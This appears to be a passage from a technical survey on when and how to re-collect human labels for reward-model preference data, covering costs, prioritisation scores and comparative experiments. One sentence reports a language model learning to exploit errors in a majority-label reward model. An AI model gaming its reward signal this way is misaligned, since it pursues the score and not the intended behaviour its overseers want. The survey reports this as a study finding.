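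A team can get a dollar figure by flipping many labels at once and measuring the effect. In Wu's experiment with HH-RLHF, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Suppose a team would pay $50,000 for one more point of accuracy and has 100,000 comparisons that behave the same way. Flipping 10,000 labels would then cost it $45,000, or $4.50 per label. Turning a correct label into a wrong one loses 2V, so V is about $2.25.

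However, going from 10% to 30% of labels flipped lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points, which puts V at $4.50. If each judgment costs 50 cents, the lower estimate implies stopping at one label per comparison, while the higher one implies collecting labels until one side leads by two. Both estimates are probably too low, because flipping corrected some labels that were wrong. The value the team put on a point of accuracy is also mostly a guess.

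An average doesn't show which labels matter most. The weight adjustments in Driss and colleagues' method roughly estimate how much each label matters, but only for subjects that the trusted set covers. If the set has no medical questions, medical labels will seem to matter very little.

V also depends on how many similar comparisons there are. If the model can learn the same thing from 500 other labels, correcting one more will make almost no difference. But a judgment can be worth much more if the team also uses it to help label other comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave AI judges similar human-labeled comparisons as examples. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and the project ended up with 26 million curated ones. A human error in such a system could also spread to many other labels.

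A wrong label can do more harm than a correct one does good. A label that rewards a response for ignoring signs of a medical emergency might teach the model something dangerous, while the correct label only reinforces what the model already does. If a wrong label does 9V of harm instead of V, the team should keep a label only when q is above 0.9. At q = 0.95, one disagreeing judgment would lower q to 0.83, and the team would drop the label. That judgment was worth nothing when the harm was V, but is now worth 0.17V, even without considering any later judgments.

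Setting V separately for each comparison probably matters more than any refinement of the stopping rule. If a judgment costs 50 cents, an expected gain of 0.17V justifies buying it once V exceeds about $3. A team that uses the same V for every comparison will spend too little on checking safety labels that look reliable, because V is higher for those labels.

### What a judgment costs

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimate of 10 to 70 cents per comparison is a reasonable starting point for general chat data. The lower figures probably apply to easy comparisons, where a second judgment is worth the least. Some of the researchers also labeled comparisons without pay, so a company might have to spend more for the same work.

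A specialist who charges $120 an hour and needs five minutes costs $10 per judgment, 20 times as much as a labeler who charges 50 cents. With q at 0.7, a judgment from a 95% accurate specialist is worth 0.5V, compared with 0.2V from an 80% accurate labeler. The specialist adds 0.3V for an extra $9.50, which is worthwhile only if V is above about $32. A V that high is unlikely for ordinary chat but plausible where a wrong label could teach a model to give harmful medical advice.

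Delay can matter more than price. The Skywork project had fewer than 20 annotators, produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week and took roughly nine months. Asking a second judge only after the first disagrees saves money but takes longer for each comparison, because the team must wait for the first answer. A team can limit the delay by working in rounds, sending out the whole batch first and then only the disagreements. Judgments that arrive after training has finished can't be used until the next training run.

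The cost of retraining is spread over the whole batch of new judgments. If a training run costs $2,000 and the team would not otherwise have done it, it adds $5 to the cost of each judgment in a batch of 400, ten times the price of a 50-cent label. In a batch of 20,000, it adds only 10 cents each. A few corrected labels are therefore rarely worth a special training run, but the team can save them for the next planned one.

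These costs fit together as follows. Suppose that a team has 10,000 labels with q at 0.85 and plans to ask a second judge only when the first disagrees:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Judgments needed | 12,900 |
| Cost at 50 cents each | $6,450 |
| Time at 2,500 judgments a week | about 5 weeks |
| One extra training run | $2,000 |
| Expected gain | 1,240V |
| V needed to break even | $6.81, or $5.20 without the extra run |

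Collecting two judgments on every comparison would cost $10,000 and take eight weeks, without correcting any more labels. The existing label is still the more likely one if the first new judge agrees with it or if the two new judges disagree with each other.

### Buying a better judgment

Because the value of a judgment depends on p − q, a small improvement in the judge can make a large difference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways of curating reward model data with human annotators. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points over the starting model. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points. When annotators also followed a full checking procedure, with access to search engines and AI assistants, the gain was 3.2 points.

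They also had different kinds of judges label comparisons that people had already checked. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched the existing labels 81% of the time, AI judges alone 75%, and AI judges shown similar human-labeled examples 93%. If these figures were true accuracies, a judgment on a label with q = 0.8 would be worth 0.02V from a person without tools and 0.26V from an AI judge shown examples. The 0.26V estimate is probably too high. The examples came from the same checked dataset, so the AI judges may have learned to reproduce its mistakes.

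A team may also have to choose between a quick comparison and a more thorough judgment. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), a method for dividing a budget between the two. In one of their examples, two AI models estimate how risky a social media post is. A moderator can quickly say which estimate seems closer, or carry out an expensive investigation to find the true risk.

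PCAL uses an initial set of fully labeled examples to estimate how much each kind of judgment would reduce the uncertainty in the final result. It then chooses the mix that reduces it most within the budget. It can also select which examples get which kind of judgment.

The best mix includes some preferences if a true answer costs more than (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃) times as much as a preference. Here e₃ is the information in the AI estimates alone, e₂ is the information after adding a preference, and e₁ is the information after adding the true answer. For example, if a true answer adds 12 units of information and a preference adds 3, preferences are worth buying when a true answer costs more than four times as much as a preference.

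Dong and colleagues also prove that preferences can't completely replace true answers. If the true answers contain information that the preferences lack, the uncertainty in the result grows without limit as the share of true answers approaches zero. For example, a person who says which of two estimates is closer doesn't reveal whether both are far too low.

A test of PCAL estimated how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe", using 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model each predicted the ratings. A true rating cost between 20 and 200 times as much as a preference. PCAL gave a more precise estimate than spending the whole budget on true ratings, and its margins of error were still about as reliable as they should be.

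This is only indirect evidence about training a reward model. PCAL estimated a single relationship, and Dong and colleagues calculated each preference from the true rating, so the preferences contained no human errors. Real preferences would add less information and be worth buying only at a lower price. The test also used 1,000 fully labeled requests to plan how to label another 2,000, and left those first 1,000 out of the final estimate. A team with a small budget could spend much of it on labels used only for planning.

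## Choosing which comparisons to send back

Few teams can calculate the value of another judgment for every comparison, because they would need to know how likely each label is to be right and how much it matters. They can instead use simpler scores to rank comparisons by how much another judgment would probably help. They then send the highest-ranked comparisons to new labelers, retrain the model and rank the comparisons again.

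### Why mixed votes are a poor guide

Sending back the comparisons with the most evenly mixed votes can work worse than giving every comparison the same number of votes. When Sheng and colleagues tested this rule with simulated labelers, it helped at first but improved the labels less in the long run.

Sending back the comparisons with the most mixed votes fails because mixed votes can still give a clear answer. If labelers are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about which side is correct. But it is more mixed than a vote of 3 to 1, so it keeps getting sent back for more labels. Comparisons with three identical votes are never sent back, even though at this accuracy those votes are wrong 23% of the time.

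Sheng and colleagues replaced this rule with a score for label uncertainty. Before any votes, it treats every possible share of labelers who would choose response A as equally likely. After some votes, the share follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. If A is ahead, the score is the probability that the true share is below one half:

label uncertainty = P(share < 0.5), where share ~ Beta(votes for A + 1, votes for B + 1)

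After one vote for A, the probability that the share is below x is x², so the score is 0.5², or 0.25. After three votes for A and none for B, the score is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06.

| Votes | Majority's share of votes | Label uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 0 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.31 |
| 3 to 0 | 100% | 0.06 |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 0.34 |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 0.02 |

The score falls as evidence accumulates, even if the votes stay mixed. It never reaches zero, so an example with three identical votes can return to the top of the list once the others are settled. However, the score doesn't account for labeler accuracy. A team that has an accuracy estimate from a pilot should use it, because three identical votes from labelers who are 60% accurate leave much more doubt than a score of 0.06 implies.

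### Adding the model's uncertainty

A model trained on the other labels can also help to show where an answer is in doubt. Sheng and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten models and measured how close the average was to an even split:

model uncertainty = 0.5 − |average probability − 0.5|

A model prediction of 60% has an uncertainty score of 0.4, and a prediction of 95% has a score of 0.05. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two uncertainties (the square root of their product), so it is high only when both the votes and the model's prediction are uncertain. With a 2–1 vote, the combined score is 0.35 if the model predicts 60% and 0.13 if it predicts 95%.

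They tested the scores on the 12 classification datasets described earlier, with labelers who were right 60% of the time. Every example started with three labels, and each strategy then determined which examples got more.

| How the strategy chose examples | Average accuracy of the trained model |
| --- | --- |
| Equal relabeling | 73.7% |
| Label uncertainty | 76.4% |
| Model uncertainty | 78.8% |
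| Both combined | 79.5% |

The combined score beat equal relabeling on all 12 datasets. Model uncertainty alone was the best strategy on three datasets but worse than equal relabeling on two, so it is a riskier choice. When labelers were 80% accurate, the combined score still improved the labels faster than equal relabeling, but model uncertainty alone no longer did.

### Measuring what a label would change

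Sheng and colleagues chose only among examples that already had labels. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, studied the more general problem in which the next label can go to an old example or a new one.

A common method, labeling whatever the model is least sure about, can get stuck. Suppose the model is unsure about an example that already has five identical votes. A sixth vote probably won't change the majority, so the retrained model will be the same as before and the method will select the same example again.

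Adding label uncertainty to the score can prevent this, but if uncertainty gets too much weight, the method would collect labels only for new examples, because an example with no votes has the most uncertain label.

Lin and colleagues proposed impact sampling, which estimates how much a label would change the model:

1. Train the model on the current labels.
2. Add an imagined label for A to one example, train again, and count how many predictions change across a sample of the data.
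3. Do the same with an imagined label for B.
4. Repeat this for other examples, and buy a label for the one with the largest effect.

The best version uses the larger of the two effects instead of their average, because a model trained on noisy labels can be badly wrong about which label is likely. It also accounts for changes that take more than one vote. If an example has two votes for A, one vote for B would not change the majority, so the method calculates the effect of reversing the majority and divides it by three, the number of B votes needed.

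In simulations with 75% accurate labelers and 90 features, impact sampling produced more accurate models than all the alternatives. With 10 features, every method did about equally well. With real labels, impact sampling showed a clear gain on 2,000 sentences labeled by Mechanical Turk workers, but no statistically significant gain on images from Galaxy Zoo.

Impact sampling is too slow for large models. Choosing 1,000 labels for the sentence task took more than seven hours, even with logistic regression and a shortlist of seven candidates at a time. That is about 26 seconds per label, roughly how long a person would need to provide one. Retraining a large reward model twice for every candidate would cost far more than the labels. The gradient calculations that Driss and colleagues use to set weights are a more practical way to estimate a label's effect.

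### When the model contradicts the label

The combined score from Sheng and colleagues is the same whether the models are sure that a recorded label is wrong or equally sure that it is right. In the study-tips comparison, the models gave the recorded label a probability of only 0.3%. Their uncertainty is therefore 0.003, and the combined score is about 0.03, near the bottom of the list.

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, give high priority to labels that the model confidently contradicts. Their method first combines the votes and the model's prediction to find the most likely answer. It then averages several estimates of the probability that this answer is right:

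- the model's prediction
- one estimate for each vote, such as 80% if the labeler chose this answer and 20% if not
- an even guess, which is 50% when there are two possible answers

Each comparison's score is a weighted average of the model's prediction, the labelers' votes, and a 50/50 guess. The weights depend on how accurate the model and each labeler seem to be. The 50/50 guess lowers the scores of comparisons with few votes, because it makes up a larger share of their average. The comparisons with the lowest scores go back to labelers first.

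For example, suppose that all the weights are equal and labelers are right 80% of the time:

| Comparison | Score |
| --- | --- |
| One vote, and the model agrees with 90% confidence | 0.73 |
| No votes, and the model is 90% confident | 0.70 |
| No votes, and the model is 60% confident | 0.55 |
| One vote, and the model disagrees with 90% confidence | 0.53 |
| Five votes for each response, and the model is undecided | 0.50 |

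The method gives labeling a new comparison priority over rechecking one on which the model and labeler agree. If they strongly disagree on an old comparison, rechecking it takes priority.

The last row shows a problem for preference data. Goh and Mueller designed the score to give lower priority to examples on which many people have already disagreed. This works when there are ten possible answers, because an example with no votes can score close to 0.1. With only two answers, 0.5 is the lowest possible score, so an evenly split comparison goes to the front of the queue however many votes it has. A team using this score should limit the votes per comparison.

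Goh and Mueller tested ActiveLab on photographs labeled by people and on robot sensor data with simulated labelers. Models trained with ActiveLab were more accurate than those trained with the other methods for the same number of labels. On the sensor data, allowing second labels was never worse than labeling only new examples, and it helped most when more than 20% of labels were wrong. This contradicts the skepticism about relabeling in Lin, Mausam and Weld's 2014 paper, although they didn't test a method that chose which examples to relabel.

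A model must not be used to check labels it was trained on, because it may have memorized their mistakes. Goh and Mueller therefore split the data into five parts and used a model trained on four to score the fifth. They also adjusted the model's confidence to match the labelers' votes. For preference data, this means training five reward models, which takes a lot of compute, but much less than impact sampling.

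### Setting aside part of the budget

Choosing informative examples can make labeling errors more harmful. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) found that with moderate noise, a method that chose the most informative images to label could do worse than choosing at random. Those images had a large influence on the model, so their wrong labels did more damage.

Their remedy is to spend part of the budget, 20% in an early test, on relabeling some images. The method flags a possible mistake when an image lies close to the model's boundary between classes or when its label differs from those of similar images. It gives more weight to closeness to the boundary early in training and to inconsistency later. No image can go back more than three times, which prevents the endless loops that Lin and colleagues described.

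In a test on handwritten digits with 30% of labels wrong at random, the method reached 95% accuracy late in training, compared with 91% for ActiveLab and 88% when the relabeled images were chosen at random. Its lead over ActiveLab was smaller when the errors followed a pattern, such as labeling a 7 as a 1. After 50 rounds, the method reached 84.9%, ActiveLab 83.7%, random relabeling 74.2%, and no relabeling 70.1%. ActiveLab was ahead at rounds 25 and 35, so these results don't show which of the two is better. At 10% noise, all the relabeling methods did about equally well.

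The theory behind the method is too optimistic. At a 30% noise rate, its formula gives a 0.3% chance that a label is still wrong after three repeats. If errors are independent, all three labels would be wrong 2.7% of the time, and the majority would be wrong 21.6% of the time. Forhad and Shi also argue that asking the same annotator again works as well as asking several people. This was true of their simulated annotator, whose errors were independent, but a real person might repeat the same mistake.

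### Comparisons that tell a reward model the most

Scores for ordinary classification miss something about preference data, which is that the difference between the two responses determines what a label can teach. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. They apply it to the last layer of a reward model, which turns a list of numbers describing each response into a score. If φ(A) and φ(B) are these lists and p is the probability that a labeler chooses A, one label contributes

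(φ(A) − φ(B)) (φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ × p(1 − p)

The first part is a matrix that grows as the responses become more different. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when people are equally likely to choose either response, and close to zero when almost everyone would choose the same one. The best comparisons are therefore between responses that differ in important ways but have scores that are not too far apart.

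When responses differ in only one feature, such as how much detail they contain, the score gap is proportional to the difference in that feature. The information from a comparison is then proportional to gap² × p(1 − p), where p is the share of labelers who would choose the better response. This value is zero for identical responses, 0.20 at a gap of 1, and highest at a gap of about 2.4, where it is 0.44 and p is 92%. At a gap of 6, it is only 0.09. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, the best gap falls to about 1.7, because flipped labels remove more of the information from clear preferences than from close ones.

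Shen and colleagues choose the batch of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of the summed matrices. The determinant grows most when the batch covers many different features, so the method avoids collecting redundant comparisons. They tested eight selection methods with three language models on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method and a variant that also counts earlier labels performed best and gave the most stable results. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones.

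This is only indirect evidence about re-annotation, because Shen and colleagues chose new comparisons and used another reward model to label them. The formula can show which comparisons matter for the model but not whether an existing label is wrong, so a team would need to combine it with a measure of doubt about the label.

### A queue for preference data

A good queue starts with labels that a reward model contradicts. The simplest version sends back the labels with the largest training loss, but the strongest contradictions are not always the best use of money. Suppose the original labeler and the new judge are both right 80% of the time, and treat the model's prediction as independent evidence about which response is better. If the team can keep or flip each label, one more judgment is worth:

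| Model's probability that the label is right | Probability after also counting the labeler | Value of another judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 0 |
| 30% | 63% | 0.34V |
| 20% | 50% | 0.60V |
| 10% | 31% | 0.22V |
| 0.3% | 1% | 0 |

Another judgment is most useful when the model's confidence that the label is wrong equals the labeler's accuracy, because the two answers are then equally likely. The model's evidence against the study-tips label is strong enough that the team could flip the label without asking anyone.

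Real reward models are less reliable than this. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 agreed with some of the labels that the models contradicted most strongly. A model that has learned to favor long answers will also contradict labelers who correctly chose short ones. The team should therefore have people judge a sample of the comparisons where the model most strongly contradicts the label. If they nearly always agree with the model, the team can drop or flip the labels on the rest.

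Labels from people who are less accurate than the new judge are worth checking even when the model is undecided.

High-stakes topics belong in the queue even when the model and the label agree, because V is larger. The table shows the expected gains for some assumed values of V:

| Comparison | Value of another judgment | Assumed V | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical emergency, label 95% likely to be right, a mistake costs 9V | 0.17V | $20 | $3.40 |
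| Ordinary chat, model and labeler cancel out | 0.60V | $2 | $1.20 |
| Ordinary chat, 60% accurate labeler, model undecided | 0.40V | $2 | $0.80 |
| Two nearly identical answers, same labeler and model | 0.40V | $0.05 | $0.02 |

At 50 cents per judgment, the team should buy judgments for the first three comparisons and skip the last. The values of V are guesses, but even rough guesses are enough to move the medical comparison to first place from last, where sorting only by doubt would put it.

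Near-duplicates should enter the queue as a group. If 40 prompts ask for the same thing in different words, judging all 40 would waste money, but judging three or four could show whether the whole group has a problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used similarity in a related way, checking its reward model against human labels and then looking for more comparisons like those where the model was wrong or unsure. A team should be careful about copying a verdict across a group, because a small change in a prompt can reverse the right answer. For example, advice that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a child.

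A queue like this still misses mistakes that the model shares with the labelers, which only random audits are likely to find.

### Near-ties and contested comparisons

Some comparisons look doubtful but aren't worth sending back, such as the two questions about running. But a small score gap isn't enough to rule out a comparison, because a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one can also have equal scores, and a careful judgment between them would be very useful. The team can look for such pairs by checking how different the responses are, as in the Fisher information formula.

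Once several votes have shown that a comparison is contested, the team should keep the votes as a distribution. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when disagreement is genuine, the distribution of votes is the correct answer for the model to learn.

If three people choose A and two choose B, the training loss becomes

0.6 L(A, B) + 0.4 L(B, A)

where L(A, B) is the ordinary loss for a label that prefers A. As with label smoothing, the push toward A stops at a fixed probability, here 60%. Training on the five votes as separate labels, each with a weight of one fifth, has the same average effect. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares these two ways of giving a model the same distribution. Five votes give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split, but errors in these estimates should partly cancel out across many comparisons.

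*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents RGPO, a method that estimates each labeler's reliability much as Dawid and Skene do, but allows ties. It drops comparisons whose most likely answer is a tie and gives the rest more weight when reliable labelers agree. With five equally reliable labelers, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

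RGPO improved most of the results that Huang and colleagues measured. On a benchmark of difficult questions, it raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6%, although a Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The gains don't seem to come mainly from giving split votes less weight. The Llama model's win rate was only 42.5% with these weights but without the reliability estimates, compared with 45.4% with the estimates but without the weights.

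The method is a poor fit for contested comparisons because it assumes that each one has a single underlying preference. On one dataset, it classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, and dropped them. If it keeps a 3–2 comparison, training still pushes toward the majority's choice, though more slowly, and doesn't stop when the predicted preference reaches the majority's 60% share of the vote.

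Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared reward models trained on vote shares with models trained on majority labels. On the MultiPref dataset, vote shares gave lower accuracy on one benchmark (71.7% against 75.9%) and higher accuracy on another (59.3% against 57.1%). Majority labels produced larger score gaps. When the researchers trained a language model to earn high scores, it soon learned to exploit errors in the scores from the majority-label reward model. The vote-share reward model was less vulnerable to this.

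When votes split 50–50, vote shares score the two responses equally, whether they are almost identical or each appeals strongly to half of the users. To separate these cases, Fang and colleagues trained a model to predict both an average score and how much opinions vary. They added rough ratings of whether each response was poor, average or good. On MultiPref, this raised accuracy on the first benchmark to as much as 82.1%. The ratings came from other AI models, so some of the gain probably reflects knowledge already in those models. Still, once a vote has split, asking people to rate each response separately may be more useful than collecting a sixth vote.

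### Hiding the first label

The new judge should not know what the first labeler chose. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, which was used to check an automatic scoring system. Annotators saw the prompt, a reference answer, the criterion and two responses marked A and B. They didn't see which models had written the responses, how those models had been trained, or which response the automatic scorer preferred. They could choose A, B, a tie, or a fourth option if both responses were bad or they couldn't judge.

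The last option is useful for comparisons like those Hölder-DPO flagged in HH-RLHF, where both responses answered a prompt that a model should refuse.

The order of the responses can also reveal the first label. Preference datasets often store the chosen response first, so if a team displays responses in file order, judges who notice the pattern will know which one was chosen before. The software should randomize the order for each judge and record which response appeared on which side. It should also remove earlier comments, highlighting and model scores.

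If judges know that the team sends back only suspicious labels, they may look for reasons to reject the answer that seems more obvious. The team can avoid this by mixing in ordinary comparisons and giving every batch the same neutral name. If a quarter of the batch is ordinary, 400 doubtful comparisons need about 133 extra judgments, which cost about $67 at 50 cents each. The team can also use the extra judgments to measure how often the new judges agree with labels that nobody had reason to doubt.

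## Experiments that compare the strategies

A team with a queue of doubtful labels still has to decide how to split its budget between rechecking them and labeling new examples. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ten ways of spending the same budget. The study used old models and covered text classification and question answering, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on preference data.

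### Ten ways to spend 12,000 annotations

The four tasks were deciding whether a post is offensive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, classifying a review as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and finding the answer to a question in a news article. Each dataset already had several human labels per example. The researchers simulated collecting a label by drawing one of these at random, so the errors came from real people.

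Every strategy had a budget of 12,000 annotations:

- **Single labeling** bought one label for each of 12,000 examples.
- **Triple labeling** bought three labels for each of 4,000 examples and used the majority.
- **Denoising** bought one label for each of 12,000 examples and let an algorithm allow for errors during training. One algorithm learns how often labelers confuse each pair of classes, and another learns this for each labeler separately. A third builds the confusion rates into the loss, and a fourth gradually mixes the model's own predictions into the labels.
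- **Targeted relabeling** bought one label for each of 10,000 examples, trained a model on them, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 most suspicious ones. The final training set had 9,000 single labels and 1,000 majority labels.

The four versions of targeted relabeling picked the examples with the largest training loss, the smallest margin between the recorded label and its closest rival, the lowest average confidence in the recorded label, or the greatest distance from other examples with the same label.

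Chen and colleagues trained three models of very different sizes: FastText, a simple model that ignores word order; DistilRoBERTa, which has 82 million parameters; and DeBERTa-XLarge, which has 750 million. The table gives scores averaged across the three models. The first row shows the result of using the best available label for all 12,000 examples, regardless of budget.

| Strategy | Offensive posts | Sentence inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
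| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best available labels | 82.0 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 30.1 |
| Single labeling | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| Triple labeling | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| Denoising, confusion rates | 81.8 | 59.2 | 61.1 | – |
| Denoising, rates per labeler | 81.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | – |
| Denoising, corrected loss | 81.2 | 58.8 | 61.4 | – |
| Denoising, model's predictions | 81.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 28.6 |
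| Relabeling, largest loss | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |
| Relabeling, smallest margin | 81.4 | 58.8 | 61.5 | 29.1 |
| Relabeling, lowest confidence | 81.2 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 28.6 |
| Relabeling, greatest distance | 81.5 | 59.0 | 61.7 | – |

Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers trained each model three times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. The difference between two averages in the table therefore has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points on the first two tasks, 0.7 on sentiment and 2.6 on question answering. Relabeling the examples with the largest loss beat single labeling by 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 points, and none of these gains reaches two standard errors.

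A small real gain is still likely, because this version did better than single labeling in 10 of the 11 model-task pairs. But it was the best of four versions, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

The result for triple labeling is much clearer. It came last in all 11 pairings, 0.8 to 2.4 points behind single labeling.

Relabeling also failed when the researchers picked the 1,000 examples at random. With DistilRoBERTa, it scored 80.9, 48.0, 55.8 and 6.4 on the four tasks, while single labeling scored 81.4, 48.5, 57.2 and 6.9. A rough calculation shows why, assuming two possible answers and labelers who are right 80% of the time. About 200 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. Two more votes on each example would correct 128 of these and spoil 32 correct ones, a net gain of 96 correct labels. The team could instead have used those 2,000 votes to label 2,000 new examples.

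On sentiment, about 57% of the labels with the largest loss were wrong. At that rate, the same two votes would produce a net gain of almost 350 correct labels. The true gain is probably lower, because suspicious examples tend to be harder than average.

The lowest-confidence version did much worse at finding errors, and only 19% of the examples it picked were mislabeled. It should have picked many of the same examples as the smallest-margin version, since both look for labels that the model rates as unlikely, but the two hardly overlapped. One of its top picks was the sentence "The servers were pleasant", correctly labeled as positive. This version may have sorted the examples in the wrong order.

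Relabeled data also helped models other than the one that selected it. When DeBERTa-XLarge picked the examples and DistilRoBERTa trained on them, the scores were nearly the same as when DistilRoBERTa did both. A team can therefore keep using its corrected labels when it moves to a new model.

The researchers also varied how much of the budget to reserve for relabeling on the sentiment task. The best split was to label 8,000 examples and then use the remaining third of the budget to relabel 2,000 of them. Leaving the suspicious examples out of training did worse than relabeling them.

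### Why triple labeling lost

Triple labeling lowered DeBERTa-XLarge's performance by between 1.3 and 2.4 points, and that of the much simpler FastText by between 0.8 and 1.6. This contrasts with Lin and colleagues' theory, which suggests that repeated labels should help expressive models most because such models can memorize individual errors.

The main reason is the number of examples. Replacing single labels with the best available ones on the same 12,000 examples added 0.5 to 1.5 points. Going from those 12,000 examples to 4,000 with majority labels lowered performance by 1.6 to 3.2 points. The two sets should have labels of similar quality, since many of the best available labels were themselves majority votes. Losing two thirds of the examples therefore reduced performance two to three times as much as the label errors had.

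This result fits the break-even calculation for preference data, in which single labeling is best at every noise rate if new examples are free, as they were in this experiment. If an unlabeled example had cost as much as three labels, the same budget would have covered 3,000 examples with one label each or 2,000 with three each, and triple labeling would have been at a much smaller disadvantage.

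Parameter count is also a poor guide to how easily a model learns errors in the labels. The decision trees in the earlier experiments had to learn everything from the labeled examples, whereas DeBERTa-XLarge had already learned a lot from ordinary text and needed only a modest adjustment. A model like this can probably learn the main pattern in the labels well before it memorizes the exceptions.

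Forhad and Shi's experiment with handwritten digits is consistent with this explanation. Their model started at 17% accuracy on ten digits, not far above guessing, and relabeling did much better than spending the whole budget on new images. But 30% of their labels were wrong, so the noise rate could also explain the difference.

Reward models usually start from pretrained language models, so in this respect they are more like DeBERTa-XLarge than a decision tree. They can still memorize errors if trained for too long.

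### Real errors and artificial ones

Chen and colleagues suspected that denoising algorithms do well in published tests because researchers create the errors artificially. To check, they took the best available sentiment labels and replaced 20% of them at random, using fixed probabilities for confusing one class with another. They then trained DistilRoBERTa:

| Strategy | Real errors | Artificial errors |
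| --- | --- | --- |
| Single labeling | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| Triple labeling | 55.8 | 55.2 |
| Best denoising method | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| Relabeling, largest loss | 57.4 | 56.5 |

The best denoising method scored higher than relabeling on artificial errors and about the same on real ones. The researchers expected this, but the evidence is weak because the half-point lead is well within the variation between seeds. They also point out that the eight denoising and relabeling methods scored more similarly on artificial errors than on real ones, but the standard deviation between methods only fell from 0.34 to 0.28.

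Preference data provide stronger evidence that the kind of error matters. When *Learning Where It Matters* flipped labels to favor shorter responses, the robust method Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at flip rates of 20% or more.

The number of possible answers may matter too. Targeted relabeling gained most on sentiment and question answering, where a label can be wrong in several ways. It also beat every denoising method on comments with 28 possible emotion labels, though only by 0.2 points. Labeling offensive posts is the closest match to preference labeling because there are only two answers. On that task, relabeling gained 0.1 points over single labeling and the best denoising method gained 0.3, so these results don't show that relabeling would beat reweighting on preference data.

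### Targeted human labels for preference data

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried targeted labeling on preference data. Their method starts with labels from an AI judge and uses people to correct them:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each comparison, the researchers calculate how much higher it scores the response that GPT-4o chose.
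3. They sort the comparisons by this score gap and plot it as a curve. At one end the reward model strongly agrees with the labels, and at the other it strongly contradicts them. The curve bends sharply at two points, called the elbow and the knee. Labels before the elbow are mostly right, and labels after the knee are the least reliable.
4. The most strongly contradicted labels are flipped without any human check. The cutoff mirrors the elbow, so if the elbow is at a gap of +3, every label with a gap below −3 is flipped.
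5. People judge the comparisons next to this cutoff, where the model still contradicts the label but less strongly.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that seem reliable. The process then repeats from step 2.

The method combines reweighting with new human judgments. Flipping the most implausible labels saves money because, like the study-tips label, they don't need to be rechecked.

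On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had labeled 6% of the data. On TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labeled 7%. The researchers then used the final reward model to label each whole dataset. A model trained on those labels reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

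The 6% is a share of the full dataset of 161,000 comparisons. Xu and colleagues ran the method on a random quarter of that dataset, so humans labeled about 24% of the comparisons the method used. Those roughly 9,700 labels would cost $4,850 at 50 cents each.

The same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1 point on HH-RLHF. This seems to show that choosing the right comparisons is what matters. However, the random version apparently added its labels without the extra weight or the filtering. A separate test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeler shows how important these were:

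| Version, after five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting accuracy | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no extra weight or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Reweighting alone hardly helped, and neither did targeted human labels alone, but together they added 12.7 points on HH-RLHF. The researchers explain that wrong AI labels left in the training data outnumber the human corrections and make the remaining errors harder to find. It is still surprising that human labels on a fifth of the comparisons added less than a point without reweighting.

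Collecting the human labels in rounds also gave up to 4.2 points more than collecting them all at once, because each new reward model found errors that the previous one had missed. Smaller batches showed no clear further benefit, so the researchers recommend a small number of batches, such as two.

### What stood in for the human

*RLTHF* simulated human labeling by looking up labels in public datasets, so no person judged any comparisons for its experiments. The researchers had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped the ones it contradicted, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as both the human answers and the ground truth for testing.

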